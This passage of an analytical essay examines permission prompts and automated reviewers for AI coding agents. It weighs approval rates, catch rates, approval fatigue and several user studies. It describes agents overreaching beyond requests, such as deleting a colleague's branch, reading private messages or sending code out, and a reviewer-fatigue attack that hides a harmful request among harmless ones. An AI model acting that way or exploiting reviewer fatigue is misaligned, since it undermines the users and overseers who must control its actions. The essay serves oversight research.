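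In one group, the experimenters could show the prompts and approve every one, to rule out the agent learning from refusals as the cause of any difference. They should also count risky attempts per finished task, since an agent may use more or fewer actions when it has to ask. Reliably distinguishing a rate of five per thousand from three per thousand would take roughly 16,000 actions in each group. The number would be higher in practice because actions in the same session tend to resemble each other, but still far smaller than the 775 million tool calls in the Copilot data.

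Neither of these papers reports such an experiment, nor does Anthropic's August announcement, though someone may already have run one. The nearest figures from Anthropic come from real sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

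That result is some evidence against a strong deterrent effect of prompts on agents, but it isn't conclusive. The figures count harm that occurred, so they don't separate what the agent attempted from what the reviewer stopped. They also cover only flagged sessions, and users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes.

Another complication is that auto mode also has a reviewer. If an agent is more careful when a person will check its commands, it may be just as careful when a model will. Deterrence would then be a good reason to avoid bypass mode, but a much weaker reason to prefer Manual mode to auto mode. A proper test of deterrence should also include an automated reviewer.

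Prompts may also affect the tasks people choose. Someone who expects an interruption every few minutes has good reason to give the agent small jobs and stay nearby. Anthropic complained that its old default kept people from starting a large task and walking away, but a defender of prompts could call that a benefit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They found that people set limits beforehand, watch the agent work or check the result afterwards, depending on the risk, their trust in the agent and how much time they have. This finding doesn't show whether prompts lead people to choose safer tasks.

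An experiment with fixed tasks would miss this effect. To detect it, a vendor would have to randomly assign users to different defaults and let them choose their own work. The vendor should also record how much users get done, because they may hand over fewer risky jobs partly by handing over less work.

### Whose decision it is

Wang and colleagues offer the fullest defence of keeping people involved. They argue that a reviewing model has to guess what the user wants, while a person who approves an action or writes a rule states it directly. Some of the information a reviewer needs isn't in the conversation. For example, whether it's safe to delete every temporary file in a project depends on how the project works, and a more capable model can't recover a fact that nobody gave it. They add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the reviewing model in the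 same way.

They also appeal to what companies do. Of the 21 agent products they surveyed as of April 2026, 15 asked users for approval while the agent worked. None used what they call intent anchoring, in which a model checks each action against the user's original request. They take this as evidence that companies had learned from experience to rely on people.

That part of the argument quickly became outdated. Anthropic had already released auto mode as a preview in March, and by August it was making auto mode the default and describing it as a check that actions match the user's intent. If adoption by companies is good evidence, some of that evidence now supports the opposite conclusion.

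The point about private knowledge is stronger. When an agent proposes to delete old branches from a shared server, the developer may know that a colleague still needs one of them, and a reviewing model may have no way to find out. But the prompt helps only if the developer stops to think of this, and Wang and colleagues concede that frequent prompts turn users into "OK-button machines". Their most fully developed example of direct expression is a written rule that lets an agent read files inside one project folder. Someone who writes that rule has probably thought about it for longer than someone who clicks yes halfway through another job.

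Written rules have problems too. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either asking them about each action or having a model review it. Participants also explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

A prompt might be useful even to someone who never refuses one, because they can learn from it what the agent is about to do. Fathi described UAC as "really about informing you" before a system-level change, so that you stay in control of your machine. A developer who remembers approving a new package will know where to look if the program later stops working. But this benefit also depends on people reading the prompt. In a Microsoft lab study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a UAC prompt had appeared,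 and some didn't remember seeing one. People might learn more from a searchable log of the agent's actions, though only after the fact.

If people approve without reading, a prompt can leave them with the blame and very little control. If Yan's participants had been at work, their employer's records would have shown a person approving most of the actions that went too far. The records would look the same whether that person had considered the command carefully or clicked yes to get back to work. Anthropic similarly complains that prompts place "the review burden on users". Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

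Still, removing the prompt doesn't necessarily remove the blame. The Gusto engineer uses auto mode for much of his work but considers himself responsible for what happens. If an agent deletes a colleague's branch without asking, the colleague will probably complain to the developer who gave it the task, even though that developer never had the chance to say no. The best reply available to people who want to keep prompts is that being responsible for a command you never saw may be even worse than being responsible for one you approved too quickly.

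It may also matter who starts the request. In a discussion of Windows 7, the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security site, noted that users on traditional Unix systems have to request extra rights themselves, for instance by typing "sudo" before a command. The site considered it far more dangerous for a program to make the request, which leaves the user "with a judgment call to make". Permission prompts for agents work this way, since the agent chooses both the command and when to ask.

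Auto mode handles a few actions more like sudo. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to switch out of auto mode or run the command personally. This would be frustrating for routine work, because typing a command takes more effort than clicking yes. The extra effort seems reasonable for something as rare and serious as sending a company's source code elsewhere, and it would leave much less doubt about who made the decision.

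## What an approval rate can and cannot show

Vendors take a 97% approval rate as a sign that users have stopped reading prompts, while people who want to keep the prompts reply that you'd expect a high rate if accidents are rare. A short formula helps to check how far the rate supports either view.

### The formula

Users refuse some dangerous requests and some harmless ones. Let q be the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. Refusals of dangerous requests then make up a share qc of all prompts, and refusals of harmless requests make up (1 − q)f. Users approve everything else, so the approval rate A is:

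A = 1 − [qc + (1 − q)f]

Anthropic hasn't published q or f for Claude Code, so the values here are only illustrations. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous (q = 0.1%) and users refuse 2.9% of the harmless ones. Compare a careful reviewer, who catches 95% of dangerous requests, with a careless one, who catches 13.6%, the share that paid testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. Over 10,000 prompts, they would do this on average:

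| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests shown | 10 | 10 |
| Dangerous requests refused | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 289.7 | 289.7 |
| Approval rate | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The careless reviewer lets through about 17 times as many dangerous requests, but the two reviewers' approval rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The approval rate (A) changes with the catch rate (c) only in proportion to the share of requests that are dangerous (q). Here that share is one in a thousand, so an 81.4-point difference in catch rates changes the approval rate by only 0.08 points.

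A vendor with millions of logged prompts could detect a gap that small, but couldn't tell what caused it. If the careful reviewer refused eight fewer harmless commands in 10,000, the gap would disappear. So the approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is careful. It also can't show whether a prompt is useful, which depends on how many dangerous requests the prompt stops and how much damage they would have done.

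The 97% approval rate rules out the most extreme version of the vendors' claim, that every user approves every request. Some users refuse some requests, so at least some of them are looking at the prompts at least some of the time.

### When danger is common

An approval rate is more informative if many of the requests are dangerous. Users can't refuse more dangerous requests than they refuse in total, so the share of dangerous requests they refuse, c, is at most (1 − A)/q, where A is the approval rate and q is the share of requests that are dangerous. If one request in ten were dangerous and users approved 97% of all requests, they would be refusing at most 30% of the dangerous ones. If only one in 1,000 were dangerous, the formula would give a ceiling far above 100%, so the approval rate would put no limit on c.

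*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides numbers for the high end. In the simulated day that participants supervised, seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so q was about 39%. Participants who had to answer a prompt for every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and approved 94.1% of the actions their task required. The formula gives an approval rate of about 73% for these figures. If the participants had blocked only 13.6% of the overreach, the rate would have been about 91%, and anyone comparing the two rates could have seen that something was wrong.

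If the same people, with the same catch and false alarm rates, answered prompts of which only one in 1,000 was dangerous, they would approve about 94%. That is between Anthropic's two figures, even though they would still stop three dangerous requests in five. People may well look less carefully when prompts are rarely dangerous, so I'd expect their catch rate to fall, but we couldn't tell from the approval rate whether it had.

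### A reviewer that approves 99%

Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests in internal traffic from March 2026, a larger share than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. If a 97% approval rate suggests that people are clicking through reflexively, a 99.1% rate should suggest that the model is even less careful.

OpenAI rightly treats the approval rate as a measure of usability (how rarely the reviewer blocks an action), not safety. To measure safety, it built separate test sets, because its own traffic contained too few dangerous cases. In one of them, Auto-review, its reviewer model, denied 90.3% of the synthetic cases of overreach. People who answer permission prompts should likewise be judged by how they handle dangerous requests.

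OpenAI measured the 99.1% "against user-approved queries", which seems to mean that the sample contained only requests that users had approved. If those users had approved 97% of everything they saw, Auto-review's approval rate on the full set could be anywhere between 96.1% and 99.1%, depending on how many of the other 3% it approved. The people in the comparison were also answering prompts about a different product. The figures therefore don't establish that Auto-review is more permissive than a typical user, but they do show that it would be odd to treat a high approval rate as proof of carelessness.

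Anthropic's own classifier, as the company described it in March, is an even clearer case. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. If nearly all those calls were harmless, adding the second stage raised the approval rate from about 91.5% to 99.6%. The two stages together also let through somewhat more of the dangerous actions in a separate test set than the first stage alone did, but almost all of the rise in the approval rate came from correcting false alarms, so it was not evidence that the classifier had become inattentive.

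### What the count leaves out

The formula treats all prompts alike, and using it means assuming that they are the right ones to count. An approval rate covers only the requests that reached a person, which depend largely on users' settings.

Allow rules remove the requests that users approve most readily, so they can lower the approval rate without making users more attentive. Suppose someone approves 97 of every 100 prompts, then writes rules covering 50 of the commands they always approve. They now see 50 prompts and approve 47, so their approval rate falls to 94%, although they still refuse the same three requests. A sandbox that cuts prompts by 84%, as Anthropic's did internally, can have a larger effect. If a user refuses 30 of 1,000 prompts, and the sandbox removes 840 that they would have approved, their approval rate drops from 97% to about 81%.

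An approval rate also depends on how the vendor counts the answer "yes, and don't ask again". This answer may appear in the log as a single approval, but it can authorise hundreds of later commands that never appear there. Anthropic doesn't explain how these answers are counted in the 97% figure.

Approval rates exclude bypass sessions, which have no prompts to approve. Before the default changed, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. Suppose a quarter of all prompts go to people who approve everything and the rest go to people who approve 96%, making the overall rate 97%. If the first group switches to bypass mode, the rate falls to 96%. This looks like slightly better oversight, but the least careful users have lost the small chance they had of noticing a problem when prompted.

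"Users approve 97%" can describe the share of all prompts approved rather than a typical user's approval rate. If one heavy user answers 900 prompts and approves 99% of them, while ten light users answer ten prompts each and approve 80%, the combined rate is 97.1%, even though ten of the eleven users approve only 80%. Anthropic hasn't said whether it pooled all prompts or averaged across users, but pooling is the natural reading. A pooled rate gives the most weight to the people who see the most prompts, who are also the most exposed to approval fatigue, so it may exaggerate how casually most users approve prompts.

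People seem to differ a lot in how carefully they review permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents believed they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The proportion varied by action, with 36% for access to the internet and other connected tools and 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files.

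These surveys are better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, because they asked people how they review requests. The answers are self-reported, and some people who claim to read carefully probably don't. Still, the differences between types of action suggest that many users save their attention for requests that look risky. A single approval rate could hide this pattern, because risky-looking requests are a small part of what users see.

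Refusals are also hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changing more than requested (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. The question covered all kinds of intervention, including interrupting the agent, but people probably refuse permission prompts for similar reasons.

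So a good part of the 3% may be people telling Claude to use a different library. Whether such a refusal counts as a catch or a false alarm depends on how broadly we define a dangerous request. I have treated these requests as harmless, which puts the refusals in f, although the user had a good reason for each of them. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. Refusals would be much more informative if logs recorded the difference.

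### From 93% to 97%

Anthropic's figures imply that refusals fell by more than half between March and August. It's tempting to read this as approval fatigue getting worse, but there are at least four explanations for the rise:

- The agent may have improved, so that it proposed fewer commands that users wanted to change.
- Users may have been paying less attention.
- Different people may have been answering. According to Anthropic's economic research, coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025, and newer users may know less about what a command does, or have fewer opinions about how to do the task.
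- The prompts may have been different, either because Claude Code changed what it asks about or because people gave it different work.

The formula limits the second explanation. Even if users had caught every dangerous request in March and none in August, the refusal rate would have fallen only by q, the share of requests that are dangerous. A four-point fall would therefore require at least one request in 25 to be dangerous. If danger is much rarer than that, most of the fall must have come from harmless requests. Less attention could still be the cause, because a user who stops reading also stops correcting the agent's choice of library, but a better agent would produce the same fall.

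Auto mode, which became available in March, may have lowered the approval rate. It presumably attracted people who were tired of answering prompts. If they had been approving nearly everything, the rate would have fallen when they switched, so the other causes would have to have raised it by more than four points.

The published data aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Tracking the same users over time, with separate approval rates for each type of command, would rule out some of them. Telling whether the agent had improved or the user had become less attentive would also require an independent check of the commands.

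### When a prompt is worth answering

Suppose we knew exactly how attentive users were. We would still have to decide whether to keep prompting them. A prompt costs something each time someone answers it and prevents a loss only when the request is dangerous and the user catches it. If L is the average loss from a dangerous request that gets through, and k is the cost of answering one prompt, then the prompt is worth its cost when:

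q × c × L > k

The approval rate doesn't appear in this inequality. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous (q = 0.01%) and answering each one takes five seconds of a developer's time at $100 an hour, or about $0.14. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the prompt breaks even if the average loss is about $10,200. With a catch rate of 60%, roughly what Yan found, it breaks even at about $2,300.

Five seconds is a guess, but a reasonable one. Yan's participants took 142.1 seconds on average to answer their 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each, although they were people from outside the software industry reading descriptions in plain language. The table shows how the break-even loss changes with the time a prompt takes, keeping the other numbers the same:

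| Time lost per prompt | Cost | Break-even loss, 13.6% caught | Break-even loss, 60% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $0.03 | $2,000 | $460 |
| 5 seconds | $0.14 | $10,200 | $2,300 |
| 8 seconds | $0.22 | $16,000 | $3,700 |
| 1 minute | $1.67 | $123,000 | $27,800 |

A careless answer in one second can be about as worthwhile as a careful one in five, because the careless user catches much less but also spends much less time. This weakens the argument that prompts aren't worth having because users click through them, at least if the time spent answering is the only loss. If each prompt also breaks the developer's concentration for a minute, or leaves the agent idle while the developer is at lunch, prompts would have to prevent much larger losses to be worth having.

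The base rate of dangerous actions matters just as much, and nobody seems to have published one for permission prompts. Anthropic tested its classifier on only 52 real examples of overreach, explaining that it can record one only when Claude attempts something dangerous in a real session. The small number suggests that such attempts are rare, but you can't calculate a rate without knowing how many sessions Anthropic searched.

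OpenAI's figures give a rough ceiling on the share of requests that are dangerous. In its illustration, Auto-review denied seven of 720 requests. If every denial was correct and the model catches 90.3% of dangerous requests in real use, as it did with the synthetic overreach, about 1.1% of the requests were dangerous. If some denials were false alarms, the true figure is lower. At 1.1%, a five-second prompt that catches 13.6% of dangerous requests breaks even if each one it misses would cause a loss of only about $95. For Claude Code's users, if they refuse 3% of prompts and catch 13.6% of dangerous requests, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 22%, which is too high to be useful.

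People may also disagree about which requests are dangerous. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 agent actions in the role of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The reviewers were simulated, and Turan deliberately chose many hard cases, but a team measuring its own base rate could easily find similar disagreement.

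The values of q and L also vary between actions, so it makes little sense to keep or remove all prompts together. A prompt before deleting a folder of temporary files may never justify the five seconds it takes. But if a command changes a company's production database, where one mistake might cost $100,000, a prompt would be justified even if the reviewer were careless and only one such command in 50,000 were dangerous. The expected saving would be about $0.27 per prompt.

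### Prompts that use up attention

So far, k has covered only the time a prompt takes. If answering one prompt makes people less careful with the next, k should also include the dangerous actions they miss as a result. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who is perfect up to a set number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 25, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about 64% of actions let 42% through, even though some dangerous actions ran without review.

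Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and that confirming it would take a study of real people. The argument doesn't depend on those particular numbers, though. Suppose an extra prompt lowers a user's catch rate by a tenth of a percentage point on each of the next 100 prompts. Together, those reductions let through extra danger equal to a tenth of what one of those later prompts carries on average. If the user catches 60% of dangerous requests, and each missed one does similar harm, the extra prompt makes the user safer only if its action is more than a sixth as likely to be dangerous as the later ones. Below that, the prompt lets through more danger than it stops, even if answering it takes no time.

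Saving users' attention for riskier actions is the strongest reason I can see for removing routine prompts, and it applies whether users approve 80% of them or 99%. It also gives vendors a reason to keep the prompts for those riskier actions.

### What a person adds to another reviewer

All of these calculations compare a prompt with letting the action run unreviewed. If a model also reviews every action, the person's catch rate overstates the benefit of asking them, because the model would have stopped many of the same requests. Only the dangerous requests that the person stops and the model would have allowed should count towards that benefit.

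In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (about 13.6%), but auto mode allowed only six of those 143. Asking a person as well as using auto mode would therefore have stopped only about another 0.6% of the dangerous commands. Assuming, as before, that each answer takes five seconds and one request in 10,000 is dangerous, using 0.6% instead of 13.6% raises the break-even loss from about $10,200 to about $244,000.

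Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. With their 13.6% catch rate, they should have stopped about 16 if their mistakes were unrelated to the model's. The commands the model missed seem to have been harder than usual for people to catch. This pattern may not hold when the person has information the model doesn't have, such as which branches a colleague still needs. The testers had little such information because they worked in an environment built for the study.

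The agent could instead ask the person only about actions that the model has flagged. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and the model flags 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, about 2.2% of flagged actions are dangerous. Even if the person stopped only 13.6% of those dangerous actions, asking about every flagged action would pay for itself, compared with letting them all run, once the average loss from a dangerous action reached about $47.

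Auto mode blocks flagged actions, and Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. A user who answers is deciding whether to overrule the block. This is useful when the model has flagged a harmless command by mistake, but a user who approves without reading can also let through a harmful command that the model was right to block.

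## How often people stop a dangerous request

All of these calculations need a catch rate, which can't be worked out from a product's logs because they don't record which requests were dangerous. Experimenters can measure it by planting dangerous requests, as two experiments reported in August 2026 did. People refused 13.6% of the planted requests in Anthropic's experiment and 59.6% in Yan's.

### One swapped prompt

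Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

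Hiding the purpose was important because people who expect a dangerous command will look for it. If the testers had known the purpose, the experiment would have measured whether they could recognise danger when they tried, not whether they noticed it while busy with something else.

The testers refused 143 of the commands. With this many people, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused six that auto mode allowed. That is enough to fill in the whole table:

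| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to auto mode raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

The table counts the study as 1,053 separate tests, which may overstate how reliable the auto mode figure is. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the testers shared a pool of 20, the study would still reveal a lot about people but much less about auto mode, because a classifier that blocks a command once will probably block it again. The 116 misses might then come from two or three commands.

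### Early and late in a session

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The decline among testers is Anthropic's most direct evidence of approval fatigue. An attacker could exploit it by placing one harmful request after dozens of harmless ones, and Turan notes that earlier researchers have described such reviewer-fatigue attacks.

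Each tester saw only one dangerous command, though, so the comparison is between different people rather than the same person early and late in a session. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random. If it did, answering prompts probably caused the drop. But if the command appeared at a set time, say 40 minutes in, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would include the fastest clickers, who may have been careless from the start.

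It's also unclear how many testers the 5% is based on. The overall catch rate was 13.6%, so if the rate stayed between 5% and 17% throughout, the late group included at most about 28% of testers, or roughly 300. If 15 of 300 testers refused, the true rate would be between about 3% and 8%. If 3 of 60 refused, the observed rate would also be 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 14%, and the decline might be much smaller than it looks.

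Even if the decline is real, it explains little of the failure. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the command early, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143. More than four in five of those who saw a clearly dangerous command early approved it, before they had much chance to tire of the study.

This is a problem for the proposal to show fewer prompts and keep the user as the reviewer of the rest, because that proposal depends on people becoming careful again once the routine prompts are gone. Its supporters can reply that "early in a session" might still mean after ten or fifteen prompts, and that many testers must have already had years of practice at clicking through dialogs. Someone who saw three permission prompts a week might do much better than 17%, but the experiment didn't include anyone like that.

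### How far the 13.6% applies to real users

The 13.6% figure is probably too low for real users, who have reasons to be more careful than the testers. They are usually working on their own code or their employer's, and they will have to repair whatever the agent breaks. They may also know something the prompt doesn't show, such as which branches a colleague still needs.

Other features of the test made the planted command easier to catch than a real one. Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous, and because only the text of the prompt changed, the command presumably had little to do with the agent's task. When an agent oversteps in real use, the action is usually related to its task, as when an agent told to clean up branches deletes a colleague's. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63.6% of respondents said they check unexpected requests more carefully, and 76.6% said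 the same of requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Most people should therefore have checked a planted command more carefully for at least one of these reasons.

Knowing about the evaluation could have made testers more careful or less. People often take more care when someone is watching. But a tester might also reason, correctly, that nothing in an environment built for a study can be damaged.

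Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, which is a bigger gap in the results. Someone who refused 13.6% of prompts at random would score the same as the testers. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts about as often, they were over four times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, so at least some of them had noticed something. If they refused 10% of harmless prompts, they had hardly distinguished the dangerous prompt from the harmless ones.

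With one command per person, the study also can't show how carefulness is distributed. About one tester in seven may read every prompt while the rest read none, or every tester may read about one prompt in seven. The average is the same in both cases, but the policies they suggest are different. A vendor would do well to let a careful minority keep their prompts, but if everyone's attention varies, there is no such group to make an exception for.

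The text of the announcement describes the participants as "professional testers", but the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces, describes them as "paid developers". Some professional testers never use a terminal. If many of the participants were like that, part of the 86% reflects people being unable to understand the commands rather than not reading them.

Anthropic designed and paid for the experiment, and reported it in a few paragraphs of the post that announced auto mode as the default. The post doesn't list the commands or give the number of testers behind the early and late figures, and no fuller report seems to be public. No one has published a detailed outside critique. Help Net Security repeated the results without commenting on the method. Willison, who is usually skeptical about agent security, wrote "Confirmation fatigue is real" and accepted the comparison. He asked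 for independent confirmation of a different claim about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

The exact figure therefore deserves little weight, but the main finding doesn't depend on it. If real users stopped such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still let through 59% of them.

The 89% figure is less robust because it comes from the same clearly dangerous commands, and auto mode is designed to detect actions that don't fit the user's request. In one set of dangerous tasks used for *Shall We Approve?* (2026), auto mode blocked the harmful command only 3.9% of the time.

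### An assistant that reads your messages

Yan's participants supervised a general assistant instead of a coding agent. All 113 lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Over about 11 minutes, they followed the assistant through a scripted day in which it organized their inbox, got them to the airport and finalized their trip plans. The assistant performed 18 actions, and 11 of these were needed for what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages "to fill in some details" or buying a lounge pass that nobody had requested.

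Participants read a plain description of each action, with the recipient, data or amount involved, and the technical name of the tool appeared only if they opened a pop-up. Yan compared three ways of handling permission:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people had help from a model, which let eight harmless actions run and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach.
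- 35 people wrote standing rules before the day began. For spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it.

People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Those who saw only the model's ten requests blocked 53.9%, and those with their own rules blocked 39.6%.

The second result is the most relevant to the argument about coding agents, because the setup is close to what people who want fewer prompts propose. The model had removed nearly half of the prompts, all of them harmless, so overreach made up 70% of what remained, compared with 39% for people who saw every prompt. Participants had also read in the instructions that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. With the easiest decisions gone, they took longer over each one, about 12 seconds instead of eight, but they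 still blocked slightly less than the group that saw every prompt.

With so few people, a gap of under six points could easily be chance, and the shorter list might even help slightly. Eighteen prompts are also too few to exhaust anyone, so the people who saw every action may not have been tired. Still, if a shorter list of more suspicious requests made people much more alert, some sign of it would likely have appeared here.

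Participants who wrote their own rules in advance mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about every action.

Some of that difference may arise because anyone who had chosen "never" for private data didn't get a request about it, so the people who did were probably more permissive. But the 39.6% counts those automatic refusals as blocks, and it is still about 20 points lower than the figure for people who were asked to approve every action. Yan can't explain the gap. People who had just written rules may have felt they had already dealt with the risk and treated the remaining requests as a formality.

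Assignment to the groups was only partly random. After the first 100 submissions, Yan put every new participant in the rules group to enlarge it. Among the randomised participants, the rules group (16 people) still blocked the dangerous request 25 percentage points less often than the group asked to approve every action, so the later participants don't explain the result.

How often people approved the overreach also depended heavily on what the assistant wanted to do:

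| Unrequested action | Approved when asked about every action | Approved when a model chose what to ask | Approved under own "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
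| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Yan counts all seven as overreach because nobody had requested them, but a call to the airport seems to do little harm, and 30 of the 34 people asked evidently agreed. Many of them presumably understood the request and were glad of the call, so it hardly counts as dangerous. Excluding the call, people who were asked to approve each action blocked about 68% of the overreach.

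The same applies, to a lesser extent, to the insurance and the lounge pass, which some travellers would want. The 59.6% therefore reflects both how closely participants paid attention and what they wanted, and it probably understates how often people stop things they don't want. But the participants had no real bank account or messages to protect, and they lost nothing by refusing.

People also seem to have approved things they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, participants said how they'd want an assistant to handle eight situations, including several of the same kinds of overreach. In the rules group, 56 overreach requests concerned something the participant had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. A few may have changed their minds once they saw the details, but 17 of the 35 people approved at least one such request.

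Participants also didn't notice that some designs protected them less. They reported feeling in control under all three, including the one that let through the most overreach. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found something similar in 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code. Their confidence stayed steady from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. Many ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the fault. The study looked at faulty code rather than permission prompts, but it suggests that asking users whether they review carefully enough won't reveal much about how often they catch problems.

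### Why one group caught four times as much

The two experiments differ in almost everything except that someone planted the requests:

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants who approved every action |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,053 | 34 |
| Planted requests | One per session | Seven of 18 |
| What people read | A command | A description in plain language |
| Prompts before the planted one | More than 50 for some | At most 17 |
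| Other work at the time | Coding tasks | None |
| Harm at issue | Clearly dangerous | Mostly mild |
| Refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |

Habituation, a well-known finding in psychology, is the fading of a response to something that keeps appearing. Security researchers have long suspected that it makes people ignore warnings. In *How polymorphic warnings reduce habituation in the brain* (2015), which Wu and colleagues cite, Anderson and colleagues tested for it by showing people security warnings repeatedly while scanning their brains. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repeats. If permission prompts work the same way, much of the habituation may happen within the first few, which would fit the testers' poor results early in a session.

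The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which people looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely found a tool stopped searching sooner, which was reasonable for most pictures but made them more likely to miss a tool when there was one.

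Habituation and the low-prevalence effect often occur together, but they have different causes. Habituation comes from seeing the same kind of dialog repeatedly, and would happen even if half the dialogs were dangerous. Even if every prompt looked new, the low-prevalence effect would still happen, because it comes from almost never finding danger.

That difference affects how much a sandbox can help. A sandbox should reduce habituation, because it removes harmless prompts and people see fewer prompts overall. It also makes danger less rare among the prompts that remain, but perhaps not by enough. In the earlier example, a sandbox that cut prompts by 84% raised the dangerous share from 0.2% to 1.25%, which is still close to the rarest condition in the luggage experiment.

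Rarity probably explains part of the gap between Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants. Yan's assistant overreached in more than a third of its actions, so participants soon had reason to distrust it, whereas Anthropic's testers had presumably seen only routine commands. But an effect of the size found with luggage pictures would leave much of the gap unexplained. The catch rate for the pictures fell from 93% to 70%, or by about a quarter, and the same proportional fall would take Yan's 59.6% to about 45%. This is only a rough guide, because reviewing commands is a different task from searching pictures.

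Session length doesn't fully explain the difference either, since testers who saw the dangerous command early caught it only about 17% of the time. The difference in potential harm should, if anything, have had the opposite effect, because people ought to be quicker to refuse a clearly dangerous command than a $12 insurance policy.

Wording may matter more. A reader can easily see what "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" will do. The same deletion as a shell command might be a string of paths and options without the word "delete", which the reader has to work out before deciding whether to object. Yan showed every participant the plain descriptions and so didn't test the effect of wording. The comparison only hints at what better wording could achieve.

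Whether people are busy with other work may matter just as much. Yan's participants had been told that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", and they had nothing else to do. Anthropic's testers were trying to code, and each prompt delayed them. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people monitored automation less closely when busy with other tasks. People with nothing to do but supervise can be too strict. In an experiment reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent operate websites designed to manipulate visitors. They were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks when supervising the agent, largely because they often ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But eight of them described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and often missing actions as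 a result.

So both results can be right for their own conditions. People will stop most of what they don't want if they are reading plain descriptions, have nothing else to do, and are using an assistant that misbehaves every few minutes. They will miss most of it if they are reading commands in the middle of other work and the agent nearly always behaves, which is usually the situation of a developer using Claude Code.

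The developer's position may also get worse as agents improve. Wu and colleagues recall the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's point from the 1980s that the less often an automated system fails, the less practice people get at catching the remaining failures. A better agent makes fewer dangerous requests, but the reviewer would be less practised at catching them. The total harm could still fall because there are fewer requests to miss, but by less than the improvement in the agent suggests.

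### Developers who check the code but not the commands

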